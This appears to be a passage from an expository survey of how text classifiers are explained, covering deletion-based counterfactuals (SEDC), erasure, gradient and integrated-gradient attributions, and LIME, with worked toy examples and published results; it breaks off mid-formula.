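# Explaining text classifiers: perturbation, counterfactual and prototype methods and their history

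## What text classifiers do and what it means to explain one

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It usually also gives a probability for each label. Most modern classifiers compute their output from millions of numbers or more, and nobody can tell why an email was labeled spam by reading through them. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain such decisions. For text, researchers have mainly done this in three ways. They remove or change words and observe the output, look for a small edit that changes the label, or compare the text with typical examples.

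### Spam, moderation and legal documents

Spam filtering is probably the most familiar use. Gmail, YouTube and Google Play use text classifiers to catch phishing messages, scams and inappropriate comments (Google, 2023). People who write such messages try to evade the filter, for instance by swapping letters for lookalike characters or inserting invisible ones. When Google replaced the component that turns Gmail's text into numbers, the spam detection rate rose by 38% and the false positive rate fell by 19.4%. Explanations that help an engineer repair the filter would also help a spammer get past it.

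In content moderation, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to send users a "statement of reasons" whenever they restrict content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the statement includes the type of restriction, the grounds for it and the facts of the case. It can name the rule a post broke without naming the words that influenced a classifier. In early September 2026, the Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counted about 3.8 billion statements over six months, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. These figures cover all sorts of content, including goods for sale, not just text. According to the Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own procedures.

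Legal document review is a less well-known use of text classifiers, but it shows most clearly what an explanation is good for. Parties to an American lawsuit must hand over "responsive" documents, meaning those that fall within the other side's requests. To save attorneys labour, firms train a classifier on a labelled sample and let it sort the rest. *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments on a case with 688,294 documents, of which attorneys had marked 41,739 as responsive. A judge first approved the practice in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Peck, who wrote that opinion, describes the next step in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026). In July 2026 a federal court in California accepted LinkedIn's use of a generative AI tool that made the final decisions on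 responsiveness with no training set. The plaintiffs did not object to the tool itself but asked for its error rates, which the court declined to order LinkedIn to disclose. ComplexDiscovery points out that the order sets no precedent.

Mahoney and colleagues took up the problem because lawyers distrusted labels that came with little or no explanation. One of their examples comes from the public email archive of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida. A classifier they had trained to find messages about manatee protection gave one email chain a score of 34.82, below the cut-off of 50. One passage scored 86.95 by itself, while the rest of the chain scored 2.92. The chain did concern manatees, but a long administrative discussion after the opening message had lowered its score. The researchers could see from the separate scores that the label was wrong and why.

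### From words to numbers

A classifier computes with numbers, so the text must first become numbers. The simplest way is to count words. Each word in the vocabulary gets a position in a list, and the entry at that position is the number of times the word occurs in the text. Researchers call this a bag of words because it discards word order. Mahoney and colleagues combined it with logistic regression, which gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words present and converts the sum into a probability. Their model had a vocabulary of 20,000 words.

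Word counts treat "dull" and "tedious" as two unrelated entries. Embeddings, which became common in the 2010s, replace each word with a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, set during training so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Early embeddings gave a word the same numbers wherever it appeared. BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018, computes new numbers for each sentence, so "slow" gets different numbers in "a slow plot" and "slow cooking". Practitioners adapt such a network, known as an encoder, to a task by fine-tuning it. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, used the usual method of adding one linear layer on top of the network's summary of the whole text, then training the layer and the network together on labelled examples.

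The newest approach uses no task-specific training. A user gives a large language model (LLM) a prompt containing the text and the permitted labels, and the model generates one of the labels. This is called zero-shot classification if the prompt contains no worked examples, and few-shot classification if it contains a few.

Fine-tuned encoders and LLMs are both in serious use as text classifiers, so explanation methods have to work for both. Valdes Gonzalez compared the two on four standard English datasets of film reviews, news and encyclopedia entries, and found the encoders as accurate or better at between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost and latency. The LLMs in that test, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest available. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that zero-shot LLMs matched or beat a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment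 but mostly trailed it on genre and topic, where the labels follow specific written guidelines. The most recent comparison, *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026), tested both kinds of system on ten social-media datasets in five languages. It used macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and then averages over the labels. The three best zero-shot systems scored about one point (0.01) below encoders fine-tuned on the same dataset, though the data are also consistent with a gap of four or five points, and on single datasets either kind of system led by as much as 22 points.

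### A classifier small enough to check by hand

A toy example makes the ideas concrete. Take the one-line film review

> brilliant acting, but the plot is dull and slow

and a bag-of-words classifier that estimates the probability that a review is positive. It has a bias, a fixed starting value, of +0.1. Four words carry weights: brilliant +1.0, dull −1.5, slow −1.2 and gripping +1.4. Every other word has weight 0. The score is the bias plus, for each word, its weight times its count:

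| Term | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| bias | | | +0.1 |
| brilliant | 1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| dull | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| slow | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| gripping | 0 | +1.4 | 0 |
| all other words | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **score** | | | **−1.6** |

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. For a score of −1.6 it gives 0.168, which is below one half, so the label is "negative".

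### What counts as an explanation

The last column of the table already explains the label, because the classifier only adds up those contributions and converts the sum into a probability. A model like this is interpretable by design. A fine-tuned BERT has no such column, so researchers compute a post hoc explanation by applying a separate procedure to the trained model without changing it. Most explanation techniques used on LLMs are also post hoc, according to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026).

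Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation concerns the behaviour of the model as a whole. In the toy case, the contributions for this review are local and the complete list of weights is global. The model gives weight to the word "gripping", for example, but the word had no part in this decision. Larger models need some other form of global explanation. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) calls for a set of plain-language rules that describes the model and a written line of reasoning for each text. People may want both kinds of explanation. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) tested post hoc methods in *Explainable AI for Text Classification* and found that users considered global explanations more satisfying and trustworthy, but local ones more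 practical.

The information available for explaining a classifier depends on how much access a person has to it. With black-box access, they can only submit text and record the output. With the weights, they can also compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as one of the input numbers changes slightly. (The gradient of the toy score with respect to the count of "dull" is the weight, −1.5.) Someone who fine-tunes an encoder has the weights, the gradients and a probability for every label. Customers of a commercial LLM often have less than the black-box access that many methods assume. Valdes Gonzalez notes that the service typically returns only a label or a likelihood that can't be compared across providers. The "decision models" in the study by Piccolo and colleagues, several of which appeared in September and October 2026, fill part of this gap. They take a question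 with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each answer, but the companies behind the closed models do not document how the models compute these probabilities.

The most troublesome distinction in this field is between an explanation that is true of the model and one that people find convincing. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) calls the first property faithfulness and the second plausibility, and illustrates the difference with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to any reader. If someone asked readers which words would have decided the label for them and presented that list as the explanation of the model, everyone would find it plausible, but it would have no connection with the model.

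How reasonable an explanation looks does not show whether it is faithful to the model. If an explanation of a sentiment classifier gives most of the credit to "the" and "a", it may be wrong, but Lyu and colleagues point out that it may also be accurate, because the model could be exploiting an accidental pattern in those words in the training data. Trusting a wrong explanation that looks reasonable is more dangerous, because nobody looks for the error. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Pruthi and others on attention weights, numbers inside a network that govern how much it draws on each word and that many people had taken as explanations. The experimenters trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while it still relied on gender. A user who inspected the attention weights would have found nothing wrong. Researchers still have no agreed formal definition of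 faithfulness, and the measures they have proposed often give inconsistent results.

### Three questions, three families

Perturbation methods test which words mattered by changing the text, most simply by deleting a word, and recording how far the output moves. Deleting "dull" from the review raises the score from −1.6 to −0.1 and the probability from 0.168 to 0.475. Deleting "brilliant" lowers the probability to 0.069. The result is usually a feature attribution, a score for each word or passage that says how strongly it pushed the output towards or away from a label. These methods need only black-box access, which is partly why they are popular. The best known, LIME and SHAP, make many such changes and combine the results.

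Counterfactual methods explain a label by finding a similar text that receives a different one. Deleting "dull" is not enough, since a probability of 0.475 still gives a negative label, but replacing it with "gripping" gives a score of +1.3 and a probability of 0.786. "Brilliant acting, but the plot is gripping and slow" is therefore a counterfactual explanation of the original label, although a reviewer would be unlikely to use "but" there. The edit must change the label, which researchers call validity, and it must be small, which they call minimality. These requirements conflict, since a complete rewrite can easily change the label but explains almost nothing about the original one.

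Prototype methods explain a label by showing which known examples the text resembles. A prototype is a representative example, or a learned vector tied to one, and the classifier chooses a label by measuring how near a new text is to each stored prototype. For the review above, it might give as its reason a past review, "good cast, tedious story", that was labeled "negative". The toy classifier could not do this because it stores no examples. Prototypes generally have to be built into the model before training, so most of these systems are intended to be interpretable by design. A person may still not be able to see why two texts count as similar, because the model compares vectors.

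Published surveys group these methods differently. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) classes counterfactuals and prototypes together as explanations by example and treats word scores separately, whereas Lyu and colleagues group word deletion with counterfactual examples as "counterfactual intervention". *PLEX* (2025), which proposes a way to explain classifiers without perturbation, puts attention-based methods in a separate class. The groupings matter less than the question each method answers, and a good answer to one question can be a poor answer to another. In the toy review, for example, "dull" has the largest contribution, but removing it doesn't change the label.

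### Why text is harder than tables or images

Much of explainable AI was first developed for tables and images, which are easy to change by small amounts. A loan applicant's income can go up by a hundred euros, and a pixel can get slightly darker. A word like "dull" can't be adjusted gradually in this way. Its embedding can shift by a tiny amount, but the new numbers will almost never match an actual word, so there is nothing to show the reader. Perturbing a text therefore means replacing or deleting whole words, and there are many ways to do so. The nine words of the toy review allow 512 combinations of words kept and words deleted, and a 200-word email allows about 10^60.

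Words also change each other's meaning. "The plot is dull" and "the plot is not dull" mean opposite things, but the toy classifier gives both a probability of 0.198 because "not" has weight 0. Mistakes like this led researchers to models that take context into account. In such a model, the effect of "dull" depends on the surrounding words, and a single score per word has to average over that somehow. Images pose a related difficulty, and Cesarini and colleagues observe that explanations of image classifiers usually highlight whole regions as a heatmap rather than single pixels. Text has phrases and clauses, but no equally obvious unit to highlight.

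Deleting words also damages the sentence. Without "plot", "dull" and "slow", the review reads "brilliant acting, but the is and". Very little of a fine-tuned encoder's training text will have looked like this, so researchers call it an out-of-distribution input. Lyu and colleagues warn that a model's confidence may fall simply because the input has become nonsense, regardless of how important the missing words were. The toy classifier avoids this problem because it is linear and only adds up word weights, so deleting a word changes the score by exactly that word's contribution. With an encoder or an LLM, the change in score combines the effect of losing the word with the effect of the unnatural text that remains, and the output alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

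## Removing words to see what changes, 2008–2016

Early perturbation methods dealt with tables, not text. In 2008 Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*, explained a single prediction by withholding one attribute at a time and measuring how much the output changed. Most models can't process a row with a missing entry, so they tried each value the attribute could take and averaged the predictions, weighting each by how common the value was. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant who rents a home a 0.8 probability of refusal, and would give the same applicant 0.3 as a homeowner. If 60% of applicants own their homes and the rest rent, the average is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5, so renting gets a score of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

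Removing one attribute at a time can fail when two attributes have the same effect. If a classifier labels a review negative whenever it contains "dull" or "slow", a review with both words stays negative when either one is removed. Both words therefore score zero, even though they alone decided the label. Removing them one after the other doesn't help much, because the word removed second gets the whole score. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, describe how researchers first responded by comparing the outputs for every possible subset of attributes. This soon becomes impossible because each extra attribute doubles the number of subsets, so researchers later tried only a random sample of them.

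### A set of words instead of a score for each word

A document classifier may have a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, far more than the twenty attributes a table may have. In *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, Martens and Provost (2011) dealt with this by changing the form of the explanation to a set of words whose removal changes the label. The full version, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, appeared in MIS Quarterly in 2014. Its search algorithm is called SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification).

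Martens and Provost had two objections to scoring every word. First, the best sampling method of the time could handle about 200 variables and took hours. Second, a list of scores does not show which combination of words led to the label. Someone who knows only that "dull" scored −1.5 and "slow" −1.2 can't tell whether removing one of them would have changed the label. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the same point about credit. An applicant who learns that income and loan amount weighed most in a refusal still doesn't know whether changing one of them, or even both, would have led to approval.

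In SEDC, an explanation of a document's label is a set of words that meets three conditions:

1. Every word in the set occurs in the document.
2. If all the words in the set are removed, wherever they occur, the classifier gives a different label.
3. Removing only some of them does not change the label.

The third condition makes the set irreducible, which is weaker than being the smallest. A document can have one irreducible set of two words and another of five.

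In the toy review "brilliant acting, but the plot is dull and slow", removing only "dull" gives a score of −0.1 and removing only "slow" gives −0.4, both still negative. Removing both words gives +1.1, a probability of 0.750, and the label flips to positive. The explanation is therefore the pair "dull" and "slow".

Removing a word from a document is simpler than withholding an attribute from a table. Every applicant has some income, so withholding it means averaging over alternative values. Most words are absent from most documents, so a removed word's count can be set to zero, which is an ordinary value. Removing two words also leaves an ordinary bag of words. SEDC therefore avoids much of the trouble that deletion causes with models that take whole sentences as input.

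### How the search works

Trying every combination is out of the question for all but very short texts, so SEDC uses a best-first search, which always continues from the most promising set found so far:

1. Remove each word of the document by itself and record the new label and score. Any word that changes the label is already an explanation.
2. From all the sets tried so far that did not change the label, pick the one that moved the score furthest towards a change.
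3. Extend that set by one more word, in every possible way, skipping any combination that contains an explanation already found.
4. Run the classifier on each extended set, store those that change the label, and go back to step 2 until the search reaches its limit, which was 30 rounds in the published algorithm.

On the toy review, the first step takes nine runs of the classifier, one for each word. Removing "dull" changes the score most, so the search pairs it with each of the other eight words and finds "dull" and "slow". That makes 17 runs, compared with 512 for all combinations. The number of runs depends on the length of the document and the size of the explanation, but not on the size of the vocabulary. SEDC also needs only black-box access, provided the classifier returns a score as well as a label.

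For linear classifiers, Martens and Provost proved that the first explanation found is also one of the smallest possible. Removing a word from a linear score subtracts that word's weight times its value in the document (its count, for example), regardless of which other words have been removed. Removing k words can therefore shift the score away from the current label by at most the sum of the k largest terms that favour that label. If removing the top three words does not flip the label, removing any other three won't either. The words have to be ranked by weight times value because a word with a weight of −0.8 that occurs twice contributes −1.6, which can exceed the contribution of a word with a larger weight that occurs once.

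The proof does not hold for nonlinear classifiers, where the effect of removing one word depends on which others remain. Martens and Provost tested whether this mattered by trying to replace words in each explanation with a smaller number of other words. This shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations, each by only one word, and the extra search could take up to two hours per explanation.

Deleting words cannot explain every label. The toy classifier gives the review "brilliant acting" a score of +1.1 and an empty text +0.1, the bias, which is still positive, so no deletion can make the review negative. SEDC assumes that a document with no evidence for any other label receives a default one, such as "not objectionable", and explains why a document got a different label. Explaining the default label would usually require adding or replacing words.

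### Web pages and newsgroups

The main case study came from a firm that helps advertisers keep their ads off objectionable web pages. Martens and Provost had 25,706 pages, half of them with adult content, and a vocabulary of 73,730 words. They trained two support vector machines, a type of classifier that separates two classes with a boundary. The linear one classified 96.2% of the test pages correctly, and the nonlinear one 93.3%.

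They first tried to explain the classifier as a whole. A decision tree fitted to imitate it had 327 nodes and still agreed with it on only 87% of pages. Listing the words with the highest weights did no better, since the list needed more than 2,000 words to cover the explanations of half the pages. The explanations of 100 pages, at most ten per page, used 810 different words, some of them Spanish. Pages got the same label for very different reasons, which is a good argument for explaining them one at a time.

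In an appendix to the working-paper version, Martens and Provost applied the method to 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of about 20,000 messages from online discussion groups. They merged the 20 groups into seven broad categories and trained a classifier to tell each category from the rest. The table gives the results for both tasks, with the newsgroup results shown as ranges across the seven classifiers.

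| Task and classifier | Largest set allowed | Documents explained | Average size of smallest set | Average time to first explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult web pages, linear | 30 words | 84% | 15.1 words | 3 s |
| Adult web pages, nonlinear | 30 words | 82% | 11.1 words | 169 s |
| 20 Newsgroups, linear | 10 words | 89–98% | 1.8–3.1 words | 0.02–0.08 s |
| 20 Newsgroups, nonlinear | 10 words | 82–97% | 1.8–3.3 words | 0.14–1.3 s |

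On the web pages, the nonlinear classifier took longer to explain mainly because each run of it was slow. A page stayed unexplained when it contained too much evidence, such as dozens of adult terms, nearly all of which would have to be removed before the label changed. With the limit raised to 30 words, SEDC explained every newsgroup message it attempted.

The explanations were most useful for finding mistakes. The classifier put a medical message about organ donation in the category that contains the atheism group, and the word "atheist" alone explained the error. Other explanations contained "unm" and "umd", apparently fragments of university addresses. Martens and Provost read these as a sign of overfitting, in which a classifier learns accidents of its training data. One web page wrongly marked as adult lost that label when "searches" and "airline" were removed. Other explanations contained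 so many adult terms that the human label was probably wrong. Pages wrongly marked as adult were also easier to explain, requiring an average of 9.2 words compared with 15.3 for correctly marked pages.

Some explanations made no sense to a reader. One explained an adult label with "welcome", "investments", "fund" and four other words. In such cases, Martens and Provost suggested showing the most similar training page with the same label. Here, that page shared 44 of the document's 57 words and was also labeled adult, so the training data was probably at fault. Their deletion-based method thus used explanation by example, the idea behind prototype methods, as a fallback.

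An SEDC explanation is correct by construction in one narrow sense, because anyone can remove its words and see the label change. Martens and Provost did not test whether reading a dozen such words helps people understand a classifier better.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues call SEDC, to their knowledge, the first framework for counterfactual explanations of decisions. It came six years before the definition by Wachter and colleagues that made the term popular. Provost co-wrote both the SEDC paper and this later assessment, so the assessment is not independent. Martens and Provost also cite a 2000 paper by Mannino and Koushik on "inverse classification", the search for the lowest-cost changes that would move a case into another class. Still, a counterfactual method designed for documents existed well before the best-known work on tables, so counterfactual methods did not simply spread from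 tables to text. Later writers often missed this because they thought SEDC was only for text.

### Turning word scores into counterfactuals

LIME and SHAP, which became popular after 2016, give each word a score, so one shortcut is to delete words from the highest score down until the label changes. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, named the two resulting methods LIME-C and SHAP-C and compared them with SEDC on 13 datasets. Three were text datasets (two sets of tweets and 20 Newsgroups). The other ten recorded behaviour, such as the films people had watched or the Facebook pages they had liked, which resembles text in that each person has only a few of many possible items.

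SEDC, LIME-C and SHAP-C could each use at most 30 words or items per explanation. SEDC stopped at its first explanation or after 50 rounds. The methods hardly differed on linear classifiers, where SEDC explained 99.0% of cases on average, LIME-C 98.5% and SHAP-C 97.2%. On nonlinear classifiers, SEDC fell to 88.5%, behind LIME-C at 91.8% and SHAP-C at 89.3%. SEDC's shortfall was largest on the Facebook data, where it explained 70% of cases and LIME-C explained 93%. On data from a dating site, though, SEDC explained 77% and SHAP-C 72%.

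Like withholding one attribute at a time, SEDC fails with some nonlinear models because removing any single item leaves the score unchanged. This happens with the rule "negative if it contains 'dull' or 'slow'" when a review contains both words. The search then has nothing to guide it and picks an item at random. In a short review it will soon find the pair, but with hundreds of liked pages it can use up its 50 rounds on the wrong items. LIME and SHAP remove many items at once, so they can detect an effect that appears only when several are missing, but they depend on drawing enough samples. On a dataset with very few fraud cases, SHAP-C explained only 75% of the cases that the nonlinear model flagged when it used 5,000 samples, and could explain up to 100% with 7,000.

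Ramon and colleagues recommend LIME-C as the best alternative overall, because its speed and success rate varied little between datasets. But their own figures for text favor SEDC. With nonlinear classifiers, SEDC, LIME-C and SHAP-C all explained every tweet and about 99% or more of the newsgroup messages, and the median explanation for each method was a single word. SEDC took a median of 0.09 seconds per newsgroup message, compared with 2.16 for LIME-C and 2.53 for SHAP-C. Random deletion had to remove a median of eight words from the same messages to change the classification, so all three methods were clearly finding words that mattered. However, these were all bag-of-words classifiers, and by then most research had moved on to neural networks that read words in order.

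### From covered pixels to erased words

Image researchers have also studied models by removing part of an input. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. The probability dropped sharply where the square covered something the network relied on, such as a dog's face. This method, called occlusion, works with black-box access, and a photograph with a grey patch still looks mostly like a photograph. The square also covers many neighbouring pixels at once, which matters because any one pixel is almost redundant.

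Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the same principle to neural networks for text. They erased whole words, but also single numbers in a word's embedding and single units inside the network, by setting them to zero. To score a word, they measured the model's loss on a text, S = −log P(correct label), which is near zero when the model is confident and right. The importance of a word w is the relative increase in loss when w disappears, averaged over the texts that contain it:

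I(w) = average of [S(text without w) − S(text)] / S(text)

(The paper prints the two terms in the numerator the other way round, which would give important words negative scores and contradict its own tables.)

If "negative" is the correct label for the toy review, the loss is −log 0.832 = 0.184. Removing "dull" raises the loss to 0.644, so "dull" has an importance of (0.644 − 0.184) / 0.184 = 2.5. "Slow" has an importance of 1.8. "Brilliant" has an importance of −0.61 because removing it raises the probability of the correct label.

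Li and colleagues compared three networks on film reviews with five labels from very negative to very positive. A plain recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and carries a summary forward, was 45.3% accurate. An LSTM, which adds gates that control what the summary keeps, reached 50.1%, and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions, reached 52.6%. The importance of "wonderful" rose in the same order, from 0.7 to 3.3 to 9.5, and Li and colleagues concluded that the better networks concentrate more on sentiment words. That may be right, but the importance formula exaggerates the difference because it divides by the original loss. A network that starts out more confident therefore gets a higher score for the same absolute change in loss.

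The negative scores are more informative than the positive ones because they show which words pushed the model toward the wrong label. The top word for the bidirectional LSTM was "revelatory", in a review that called a film flat but praised one performance. Others were "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" and "bonehead" in a sentence praising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". In each case, the network treated the word as having its usual sense, although the context had reversed or cancelled it.

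Erasing parts of embeddings again revealed redundancy. In GloVe, a common set of embeddings, one of the 50 numbers representing each word mattered far more than the others in nearly every task the researchers tried, from tagging parts of speech to recognizing named entities. When they removed it and retrained the networks, the networks relied mainly on another number. When they removed that one too, the retrained networks relied more evenly on the rest and performed just as well. Both of the removed numbers tracked how common a word is. Erasure had correctly identified what the trained networks were using, but networks retrained without those numbers could still do the tasks.

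Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label, the same problem that SEDC addresses. They do not cite SEDC, and relate their search to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to fool a model. They trained a second network to decide, for each word in a text, whether to keep or remove it. The network received a reward of 1/n if removing n words changed the label and nothing otherwise, so removing fewer words brought a higher reward. A penalty for switching often between keeping and removing favored the removal of whole phrases. Unlike SEDC, this method needs access to the classifier's internal representations and does not guarantee that the resulting set is irreducible.

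Li and colleagues tested the method on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, whose writers had rated rooms, service, location and value separately from 1 to 5. For a classifier with an attention mechanism, the second network mostly removed phrases about the aspect in question. For a bidirectional LSTM, it had to remove more words and sometimes removed passages about other aspects. Li and colleagues took the more focused explanations as a sign that the attention-based classifier was better. Their evidence is thin, as they showed only four sample reviews and gave no figures for how often the label changed or how many words had to be removed. The LSTM was also a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 29.8% on rooms compared with 42.0% for a simple word-count model, so its less focused explanations may have accurately reflected how it made decisions.

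### Gradients as the white-box alternative

Erasure requires one run of the model for each word. Anyone with the model's weights can use the gradient to score every word much faster. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced this method for image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They computed the gradient of a label's score with respect to every pixel in one backward pass and displayed the result as a saliency map, where the score is most sensitive to the bright pixels. Li, Chen, Hovy and Jurafsky used gradients on text in 2015. A year later, Li and colleagues objected that the approach treats the score as a linear combination of the inputs, which is too strong an assumption for a neural network.

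A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to an input, which can differ from how much that input contributed to the score. In the toy classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to the count of "gripping" is +1.4, although the review does not contain the word. A common remedy is to multiply the gradient by the input. "Gripping" then gets 1.4 × 0 = 0 and "dull" gets −1.5 × 1 = −1.5, which are exactly the contributions in a linear model. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so the products for those numbers are added to give one score for the word.

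Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't solve the problem of redundant words. Let d be 1 if a review contains "dull" and 0 if not, and let s be the same for "slow". The function d + s − d×s equals 1 when either word or both are present, so it is a smooth version of the "dull or slow" rule. When both words are present, its gradient is zero with respect to both d and s, so gradient times input gives each word a score of zero, just as removing one word at a time did.

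Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, avoid this by measuring the gradient along a whole path. The path starts from a baseline x′ that stands for no information, such as an empty text, and goes in a straight line to the actual input x. The score of input number i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path

where F is the model's output. On the path from no words to both words, the gradient for "dull" in the smooth rule falls steadily from 1 to 0, so its average is one half. "Slow" also gets one half, and the two scores add up to the full change in the output. They always do: integrated gradients sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

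The same happens in the toy review if F is the probability of a positive label. F is 0.525 for an empty text and 0.168 for the full review, a fall of 0.357. Integrated gradients assign +0.210 to "brilliant", −0.315 to "dull" and −0.252 to "slow", which add up to −0.357. Gradient times input assigns them +0.140, −0.210 and −0.168, which add up to −0.238 and leave a third of the change unexplained.

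A program approximates the average with a few dozen to a few hundred points along the path. With text, nearly all of those points are embeddings partway between a real word and the baseline, and they correspond to no word. Integrated gradients therefore have a version of the out-of-distribution problem that affects deletion. The scores also depend on the baseline, and there is no obvious embedding for "no word". Some practitioners use a list of zeros and others use the filler symbol that pads short texts to a standard length, and the two can give different scores for the same review.

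## LIME, SHAP and Anchors, 2016–2018

Integrated gradients share the credit when two words have the same effect, but computing them requires access to the model's weights. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), which needs only black-box access. LIME deletes many words at once from a text, in thousands of random combinations, and fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs. This linear model, called a surrogate model, imitates the classifier near that one text, and its weights serve as the explanation.

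### How LIME explains a text

For a text classifier, LIME works in four steps:

1. Make altered copies of the text, usually 5,000. For each copy, draw a random number of words to delete, then pick that many words at random.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the label in question.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original text.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of each word, using no more than K words. The K weights are the explanation.

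The linear model works with whole words even if the classifier uses embeddings that no reader could interpret. Formally, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = the sum over all copies z of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here f is the classifier and π(z) is the weight of copy z. L measures how badly g imitates f, with close copies counting most. Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then refits the weights of the chosen words. The weight of a copy comes from a formula known as the kernel:

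π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the cosine distance between the original text x and the copy, and it grows with the angle between their word vectors. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. On a laptop, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds.

### Christianity or atheism

LIME's best-known example comes from 20 Newsgroups, the collection on which Martens and Provost had tested SEDC. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Stripping the headers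 did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the classifier on 819 web pages they had collected on each subject. It classified only 57.3% of them correctly. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many of the misleading words by hand, got 69.0% right. But the original scored higher on the newsgroup messages, 94.0% to 88.6%, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the version that did worse on the web pages.

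Ribeiro and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick the better of the two classifiers. Each worker saw explanations of up to six messages, with up to six words per explanation, and 100 people took part in each version of the experiment. Workers were good at this with both LIME and a greedy word-removal method modelled on SEDC, but they did better with LIME. They also did better when a program selected messages whose explanations covered many important words without repeating each other than when it selected messages at random.

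In another experiment, workers tried to repair the bad classifier. Ten people each looked at ten explanations and marked the words they considered irrelevant. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words, once per person, and showed each of the ten new versions to five more people. After a third round they had 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, and each chain of three people removed about 200 words. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers did not know the pages existed. The task suited them because anyone can see that "Host" has nothing to do with religion, but a misleading word that looked relevant would have been much harder to spot.

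In the last experiment, which used images, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, so some of the change may have come from the repetition. Later researchers tested more strictly whether such explanations are faithful and useful.

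### What LIME computes on text

Mardaoui and Garreau's *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) mathematically derives the output of LIME's released code, except for the step that selects K words. To make each altered copy of a text, the code chooses how many distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and removes every occurrence of each chosen word. On average, a copy of the nine-word review "brilliant acting, but the plot is dull and slow" therefore loses five words, and one copy in nine loses just one.

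The program also measures closeness in a crude way. It compares two lists that record only which words are present, and the cosine distance between them depends on nothing but the number of deletions. For s deletions out of d distinct words, the weight is

exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

where ν is the bandwidth, 0.25 by default. In the toy review, a copy that lacks one word has a weight of 0.97, a copy that lacks five has 0.41, and a copy that lacks eight has 0.03. Deleting "the" and deleting "dull" count as equally small changes, although only the second alters what the review says.

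With enough copies, the LIME weights settle at fixed values, for which Mardaoui and Garreau derived a formula. These values are additive, meaning that if a model is the sum of two simpler ones, its explanation is the sum of theirs. The weights for the "dull or slow" rule, d + s − d×s, can therefore be worked out term by term for a review that contains both words. For d, LIME gives "dull" a weight of 1 and every other word 0, and for s it does the same with "slow". For the product d×s, each of the two words gets about one half if the text is long and the bandwidth wide. Each word therefore gets a total weight of about 1 − ½ = ½, the same as with integrated gradients.

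The result for linear models depends on how the classifier represents words. Mardaoui and Garreau assumed TF-IDF, a refinement of word counting that gives rare words more weight and then scales the whole list to a fixed length. For a linear model on such a list, LIME returns

about 1.36 × the word's coefficient × its TF-IDF value

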